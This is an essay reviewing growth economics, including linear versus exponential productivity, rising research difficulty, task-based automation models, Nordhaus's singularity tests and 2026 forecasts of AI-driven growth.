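*Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compares linear and exponential models of American productivity growth. Since 1947, productivity has risen each year by about 2.5% of its 1947 level. Its growth rate therefore fell from 2.5% to 1.25% after 40 years, when productivity had doubled, and to 1% after 60. A straight line fitted to the years up to 1983 predicted productivity up to 2019 well, while an exponential fitted to the same years overestimated it. In most of 23 countries, the exponential's ten-year forecast errors were 30% to 60% larger than the straight line's. Productivity growth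 looked linear even during Taiwan's "miracle".

They suggest that φ is therefore close to zero. This seems too optimistic, because it ignores the growth in research effort. If 23 times as many researchers add only as much each year as before, φ must be well below zero, as Bloom and colleagues found.

A straight line fits less well over longer periods. Philippon has to change the size of the yearly step in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930, and his model neither explains these changes nor rules out another. A participant in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* cites a critique which found that exponentials fit the long-run trends better, and that the line's advantage in recent data comes mostly from how the model treats errors. A later version of the 2026 paper by Jones and colleagues limits its main claim to the United States and describes the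 other countries' figures as consistent with it. The finding is a good argument against assuming that growth will continue at a constant percentage, but it can't tell us when the yearly step will next change or by how much.

### Inventions that happen once

The economist Robert Gordon makes a historical case for slow growth in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). Between 1870 and 1970, electricity, running water, cars, aircraft and modern medicine transformed ordinary life. Gordon stresses that many of these changes could happen only once. A house gets running water once, a country moves from farms to cities once, and travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet, then stopped getting faster. Computers and the internet mainly changed entertainment and communication. They brought a burst of productivity growth between 1996 and 2004, but Bloom and colleagues note that Gordon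 considers it temporary.

Gordon is surely right that nobody can repeat the great inventions, but this shows only that future growth has to come from something else. We can't infer much from the needs people have already met about their unmet needs, such as staying healthy at 100 or having a machine do the housework. *Draft for comment*, an essay on stagnation, contrasts Gordon with the economist Tyler Cowen, who also thinks the easy gains are gone but expects the slowdown to pass.

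In a 2011 reply to Kurzweil, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves applied a similar argument to science, describing what they called the "complexity brake". In a passage Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they argue that the deeper we go into a natural system, the more specialised the knowledge we need and the more complicated our theories become. Their main example was the brain, where evolution has shaped each structure for a particular job, unlike a computer with its billions of identical transistors. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their view that understanding the brain gets harder as we learn more.

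According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen concluded that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. He argued that its software would require a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent built from scratch, and that the first alone would require a massive acceleration of science. This part of the argument is much weaker now, because engineers have made a lot of progress building AI from scratch without understanding the brain. The more general claim, that new scientific ideas get harder to find, has better support. Bloom and colleagues cite the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors now get their first patent at an older age and work in larger teams, apparently because they have more to learn.

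### What the measurements could be missing

For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from productivity growth, so anything else that holds growth back looks like a shortage of ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, separated ideas from growth by linking patents to all American firms from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of R&D rose. In the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its R&D went on to get about 20% more patents, and by the 2010s about 39% more. Firms that added patents also raised their sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. Other factors caused the slowdown in growth, especially after 2002.

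Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some of the ideas people have. A patent also needn't represent the same amount of progress in every decade. They reduced this problem by also counting citations and "breakthrough" patents, with similar results. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) finds that the return on an extra dollar of R&D in American manufacturing doubled between the 1970s and 2018. Ando, Bessen and Wang argue that if research were really becoming 8% to 10% less productive every year, managers would have noticed and cut R&D spending, but firms kept spending more.

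One explanation is that research works better than before but its results go out of date sooner. For example, VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet for personal computers, appeared in 1979. More than 18 rivals followed, and after 1983 a product from Lotus replaced it. Firms can earn a good return on such research while the economy gains much less, because part of each firm's gain comes from its competitors.

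These two studies make it doubtful that the world is running out of ideas. They give limited support to the case for a singularity, because they do not change the growth figures. If something other than a shortage of ideas is holding growth back, governments or firms may be able to remove it, but that would probably raise growth once rather than repeatedly.

Researchers may also have moved on to harder goals. Chip companies now put more effort into saving energy, which transistor counts don't measure, and some crop research only stops pests from undoing earlier gains. For cotton, research productivity fell almost fourfold if only seed research is counted, but rose if crop protection research is included. For chips, even the most optimistic count gives an eightfold fall. Only a very large error could turn the 41-fold fall for the whole economy into a rise.

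New fields keep opening as old ones decline, but they have not been enough to stop research productivity from falling across the whole economy. The economy-wide test already allows for new fields, including antibiotics, transistors and genetic engineering, which all arrived between the 1930s and the 2000s. The cancer figures do suggest that new fields can help, since research productivity rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell. The economy-wide test could mislead if all the extra researchers went into improving old products while a constant number kept inventing new kinds, but Bloom and colleagues think this unlikely.

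Whether ideas are getting harder to find also depends on how they are counted. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", Bloom and colleagues count a constant percentage gain as a constant flow of ideas, and they concede that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. A researcher in 2014 added far more transistors to a chip than one in 1971 did, but not a larger percentage. The percentage is the right measure for a singularity, because growth at a falling percentage rate never reaches one.

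### How growth could still explode

A value of φ below 1 rules out an explosion only if research effort does not respond to progress. Suppose instead that better technology makes the economy richer and the economy spends more on research, so that L is proportional to A^m. Jones's equation then makes A′ proportional to A^(φ+λm), and technology diverges at a finite date if

φ + λm > 1

Ideas can keep getting harder to find without slowing growth if each advance leads to enough extra research to make up for it. In Kremer's model of a farming world, m was 3, so φ only had to be above −2. The estimate for the modern American economy, −2.4, would have fallen just short.

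Extra output no longer leads to more people, so it would have to buy machines that do research. To see how large m could then be, suppose output is AK^a, where K is the stock of machines and the other inputs, mainly people, stay fixed. If machines increase in proportion to output, output is proportional to A^(1/(1−a)). If a fixed share of output buys machine researchers at a constant price, m is 1/(1−a). The table uses φ = −2.4 and λ = 1, and technology starts out growing at 1.5% a year.

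| a | m | φ + m | What happens to technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (roughly capital's share of income now) | 1.7 | −0.7 | Growth slows |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.9 | Growth slows, but very gradually |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1.6 | Diverges after 111 years |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7.6 | Diverges after 10 years |

The threshold is a = 0.71, approximately. The dates are too early, because they assume that the extra machines exist as soon as the economy can afford them. Still, a small change in how much machines can do determines whether growth slows or explodes. If machines could do everything, a would be 1 and the condition would hold for any φ. An appendix to *Explosive growth from AI automation* gives a more general form of this result. If an economy can buy more of every input with its own output, and doubling all the inputs more than doubles output, growth is hyperbolic.

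Research also takes time, and rounds of improvement can't produce a finite-time singularity unless they keep getting shorter. This was true of generations of enhanced people, and Forethought proves it in general.

### Estimates for AI research

This loop might close first in AI software. On a fixed stock of computers, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so m is 1 and the condition becomes λ > 1−φ. By the formula for steady growth, this condition holds if technology has grown faster than the number of researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. If so, AI that fully automated its own development could keep accelerating without new hardware.

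The comparison may overstate the returns to research, because it measures research effort by the number of human researchers. AI companies have also bought far more computing power for their experiments. If some of the progress came from that extra computing power, research effort grew faster than the number of researchers.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the condition to many fields that help one another. Better software speeds up research on chips, for example, and higher output pays for more research in every field. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, automating all software research and just 5% of the work in other fields produces a singularity within six years. That result depends on the trends and on how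 strongly the fields are assumed to help one another, so it shows what would be enough for an explosion, not that one has started.

The direct measurements of research productivity end before AI did much research, so they can't show its effect. Bloom and colleagues' data end around 2015, Ando and colleagues' in 2018 and Fort and colleagues' in 2021. The batch of mathematical papers that OpenAI published in October 2026 suggests a very large rise in output per human researcher, at least in mathematics. But mathematicians can check a proof without building anything, while most new drugs and chips are still subject to Weitzman's limit, the cost of developing and testing each idea.

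## Whether growth can escape the limit of human labour without human-like machines

In the broad accounts, people do research, pay for Weitzman's tests, supervise self-replicating factories and fill growing cities. While population rose with technology, growth produced the extra workers required for further growth. Now machines have to do the extra work, and if they have to do all of it, perhaps every broad account becomes an account of AI. Whether this happens depends on how much a few human tasks can hold back an otherwise automated economy, and on whether a machine has to resemble a person to do those tasks.

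### How the last human tasks set the limit

Suppose a product takes 100 hours of human work, and machines learn to do 90 of those hours instantly and for free. Each worker can then make ten times as much, but no more, because people must still do the other 10 hours. Those hours rise from a tenth of the product's cost to all of it.

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described a similar effect across whole industries. As farms and factories become more productive, their goods get cheaper and make up a smaller share of the economy. Services that are hard to improve make up a larger share, so growth increasingly depends on them. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

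Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built the effect into a model of automation. Output comes from many tasks, of which machines do a share β and people do the rest. How well more of one task makes up for less of another is the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, every task is essential, and output stays finite even when some tasks cost nothing. With an elasticity of ½ and no other technical progress, the model's formula becomes

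Y = 1 / [β²/K + (1−β)²/L]

where Y is output, L is the number of people and K is the number of machines, each of which can replace one person at an automated task. If people do everything, output is simply L. If machines do 90% of the tasks and their number grows without limit, output approaches L/(0.1)², or 100 times as much.

The ceiling is 100-fold here, compared with tenfold in the product example, for two reasons. People leave the automated tasks, so ten times as many work on each remaining one. The abundance of everything else then partly makes up for what is still scarce, which adds another factor of ten.

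| Share of tasks automated | Output per person with 1,000 machines each | Output per person with 100,000 machines each | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 93 | 99.9 | 100 |
| 99% | 926 | 9,100 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 100,000 | None |

As the number of machines per person grows, the human tasks also come to account for most of the costs. If machines do 90% of the tasks, people earn 11% of all income when there are 10 machines per person, 55% when there are 100, and 93% when there are 1,000.

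The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. With 90% automation, it is tenfold at an elasticity of 0 and 100,000-fold at 0.8, and there is no ceiling at 1 or above. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, also use an elasticity of ½, but note that published estimates range from below 1 to above it. The idea of a bottleneck is therefore more secure than any estimate of the ceiling.

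### From steady growth to an explosion

Continual automation can produce growth that looks ordinary. If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, the ceiling in the example rises by 2% a year. In a simulation of this kind by Aghion and colleagues, people end up with almost no tasks but still earn about two-thirds of all income. Steam, electricity and computers may have been automating tasks in roughly this way for two centuries, which would explain why growth has been fairly steady.

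With full automation, by contrast, output becomes proportional to the number of machines, as in a self-replicating factory. If technology also keeps improving, the growth rate rises without limit, though output is finite at every date. If machines do all the research as well, the level of technology can become infinite at a finite date. Automating research alone would be enough for this only if the feedback exponent φ were above zero, and the estimate for the American economy is far below zero.

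The model can also diverge without full automation if the elasticity is exactly 1. When φ is ½, for example, it is enough for machines to do half the tasks in production and half in research. (Charles Jones's corrected copy of the paper notes that the last step of the original proof was wrong, and that Philip Trammell found a proof that works.)

Full automation might not be enough either. Aghion and colleagues point out that ideas might still run out, even if machines are better at finding them. Some essential tasks may also be impossible to improve much. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved modestly and face thermodynamic limits.

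### Nordhaus's six tests

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, looked for signs that the American economy was approaching such an explosion. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021), which circulated for several years before publication, treats the economy as a mixture of information and "stuff", such as labour, energy and materials. Computing gets cheaper very fast, but people still need physical goods such as food, so an explosion depends on whether information can replace stuff.

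A simulation in Nordhaus's 2017 version shows what would happen if growth could escape the limit of human labour. It assumes that the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is 1.25. Growth exceeds the range of the chart after about 70 years. Wages also soar, even though nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.

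Nordhaus first examined consumer spending since 1929 in 89 categories. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, as Baumol would have expected, but a small group of information services gained share. The effect slowed total growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. He then ran six tests of production.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the American data showed | Result |
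|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | Capital fell slightly relative to output after 1960 | Negative |
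| Information makes up a rising share of capital | It did, mainly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Industries outside computing show hidden gains from it | No broad acceleration up to 2014 | Negative |

Only two of the six tests pointed towards acceleration, and Nordhaus called both weak. Extending the trends in those two tests put a singularity, defined as growth above 20% a year, about 100 years or more away. In *Failed Singularity Model*, an Overcoming Bias post responding to an earlier draft, Hanson counted four of the six predictions as having the wrong sign.

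The tests are good evidence that no such acceleration was under way by the mid-2010s. They are weaker evidence about the future because they rely on past relationships between capital and labour. A machine that could do a new kind of work would change those relationships, and economists could not predict when by extending past trends.

Several of the tests now have newer data. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, which would turn the first result from ambiguous to negative. On the second test, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that AI has had only a small effect on productivity so far. It attributes a recent pickup in productivity to causes older than generative AI. The data centre boom it describes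 should make the fifth test more positive, since the new buildings are full of computers.

### What the past implies about the last tasks

Jones and Tonetti also fitted a task model to American data. They estimate that machines have improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. If businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth, even with the same improvements in machines. Better machines therefore matter mostly when they spread to new tasks. The numbers are preliminary and depend on asking ChatGPT which tasks businesses automated each year, a step that Jones and Tonetti call heroic.

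If automation continues as in the past, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, output becomes infinite around 2060, but only when machines take over the last human tasks. One such task, according to *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), is deciding which matrix to invert. A person still has to do this, although a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

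Some critics think the model automates tasks too slowly. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor notes that the model's fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040, and expects at least 30% by then. In a simulation described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI does only 30% of tasks.

A burst of rapid growth is possible even with weak links. In the worked example, going from no automation to 30% can at most double output, but if that doubling took four years, the economy would grow by almost 20% a year. Growth would then slow unless machines kept taking over more tasks, so a few years of explosive growth would not prove that the economy had escaped its human bottlenecks.

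### Whether the machine has to be like a person

Nordhaus thinks growth can escape the limit of human labour only if machines replace human intelligence. Steam, electricity and online shopping made workers more productive but still required them. If an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, each pilot's productivity doubles, but if it needs none, output per pilot becomes infinite. People also keep adding new tasks, so by the time machines had mastered the tasks of 2016, there would be others to learn. Machines would have to learn new work faster than people invented it, which is why Nordhaus expects a singularity to need superintelligent machines.

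The task model gives some support to the view that growth can escape the limit of human labour without human-like machines, because it defines a task by its result. Jones and Tonetti give the example of tilling soil, which people did first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. The tractor doesn't move or think like a farm worker, just as engines replaced muscles without copying them. Software and simple robots likewise replaced most lift operators without reproducing their minds.

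For any one task, the second answer is clearly right. It is harder to apply to the whole economy, because someone has to notice each new task and design a machine for it. If people do this work, their labour still limits growth. If a machine does it for every kind of task, that machine needs roughly the range of a human mind, even if it works differently. It would then be human-level AI, and growth that depended on it would no longer fit a broad account.

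A collection of specialised machines could still produce a lot of growth. In the worked example, cutting the share of tasks that people do by nine-tenths raises the ceiling a hundredfold, whatever the initial share. That is much more than the rise in output per person over the past two thousand years, and people would still do some of the work. Whether machines can do the remaining tasks is decisive if a singularity means infinite output, but may not be if it means that human affairs can't continue as before.

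| Account | If the last tasks need a human-like mind | If other machines can do them |
|---|---|---|
| Population and ideas | Broad while population rose with technology, but needs AI to restart | Broad, with specialised machines as the extra inventors |
| Tools and combinations of inventions | Broad until people can't test or use inventions any faster | Broad throughout |
| Cities | Broad while more people keep arriving | The machines replace the missing newcomers, but it is unclear whether crowding would help them |
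| Self-replicating factories | Broad up to the number of factories people can supervise | Broad throughout |
| Networks and enhanced people | Broad, because they make people themselves more productive | Broad, but less important |

Making people more capable would also raise the limit, as the last row shows. The limit is proportional to L in the formula, so making every person twice as capable would double it without any further automation, although slow generations would restrict how often this could happen.

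Neither answer helps with services for which customers may insist on a human, such as those of a priest, nurse or musician. Even a perfect mechanical copy would not satisfy these customers. Such services would keep people working, but whether they would slow growth depends on how much everyone else spent on them.

### Theorems and output in 2026

In 2026 AI systems contributed core insights to solutions to several famous mathematical problems. Clark lists the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid motion, the Jacobian conjecture in algebra and several questions posed by Paul Erdős, and he cited such results when declaring that the singularity had begun. But in November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in American businesses outside farming had grown only 2.1% from a year earlier, a rate at the low end of the range over the previous two years.

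*AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) puts productivity growth during the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s at about 3% a year. A productivity measure that excludes the effect of running people and machines harder rose just 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They advise thinking about how rich one expects the economy to be before choosing a growth rate. Growth of 4.7% a year would double the economy in 15 years, while 16.6% would make it ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30.

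They find nothing in standard growth theory that rules out such rates, but they object that five assumptions would all have to hold. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on the automated goods. Firms would have to invest and find buyers, damage from AI-driven cyberattacks would have to stay limited, and AI would have to speed up technological progress by automating research.

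Moll has also backed this view with money. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and a partner lose $240,000 if American output per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Otherwise they win $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. The bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20%. Only growth above the previous peak counts, which excludes recovery from a recession.

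Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, published on the same day as Moll and Imas's article, presents three scenarios for the American economy to 2030, without probabilities. The shares of tasks in the table come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), and the growth rates come from the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), by the economist Diane Coyle.

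| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks done with AI by 2030 | 4% | 12% | Nearly a third |
| Output in 2030, compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| Yearly growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income (now about 60%) | 59% | 56% | 45% |

The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. Moll and Imas's baseline is only slightly below the substantial scenario, and Charles Jones, who did much to develop the theory of weak links, helped write Anthropic's model. Even the extreme scenario would land almost exactly at the threshold in Moll's bet, which is based on growth per person.

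The extreme scenario is also a counterexample to one of the five assumptions. Korinek and colleagues find that faster research raises productivity by less than 1% by 2030 in every scenario, because research still needs physical work. Growth in the extreme scenario reaches 15% almost entirely through the rapid automation of office work. A few years of double-digit growth therefore do not require an explosion of new technology, although sustaining that growth probably does. The model can't produce a singularity and leaves out advanced robots, so it does not test what full automation would do.

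### What the gap shows

AI has produced spectacular mathematics while economic growth has remained ordinary, which shows that a machine can surpass people at some very difficult tasks without replacing them in most of the economy. This supports both answers to the question of whether growth needs human-like machines. AI proved theorems without working like a mathematician's brain, but this ability has not enabled it to do everything else that people do. Official figures would also exclude much of the value of a proof, since nobody buys it and it adds to output only when someone finds a use for it.

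Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's estimate that the computer on an ordinary desk is now roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. American growth still stayed near 2% a year. Weak links, the slow-improving tasks that hold back overall output, would explain this gap.

The other explanation is a lag. Korinek, who works at Anthropic, says in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that AI will have no economic impact if nobody uses it, however amazing it is. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms still use AI little or not at all. Some of the mathematical results are also only months old. Almost all the differences between Anthropic's three scenarios appear after 2027, so 2.1% growth in 2026 is compatible with all of them.

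But a lag explains only why an effect is late, not how large it will be, and it can't explain why fifty years of cheaper computing haven't brought faster growth. Coyle adds that most studies ask how much AI could produce, and few ask what people would want the extra output for. If people mainly want things that machines can't provide, more time will not bring faster growth.

If the problem is mainly a lag, output per hour should rise first in the industries that use AI most, and then across the economy as other industries adopt it. If the problem is weak links, the industries that use AI most may improve just as quickly, but their prices will fall, their share of spending will shrink, and total growth will hardly change.
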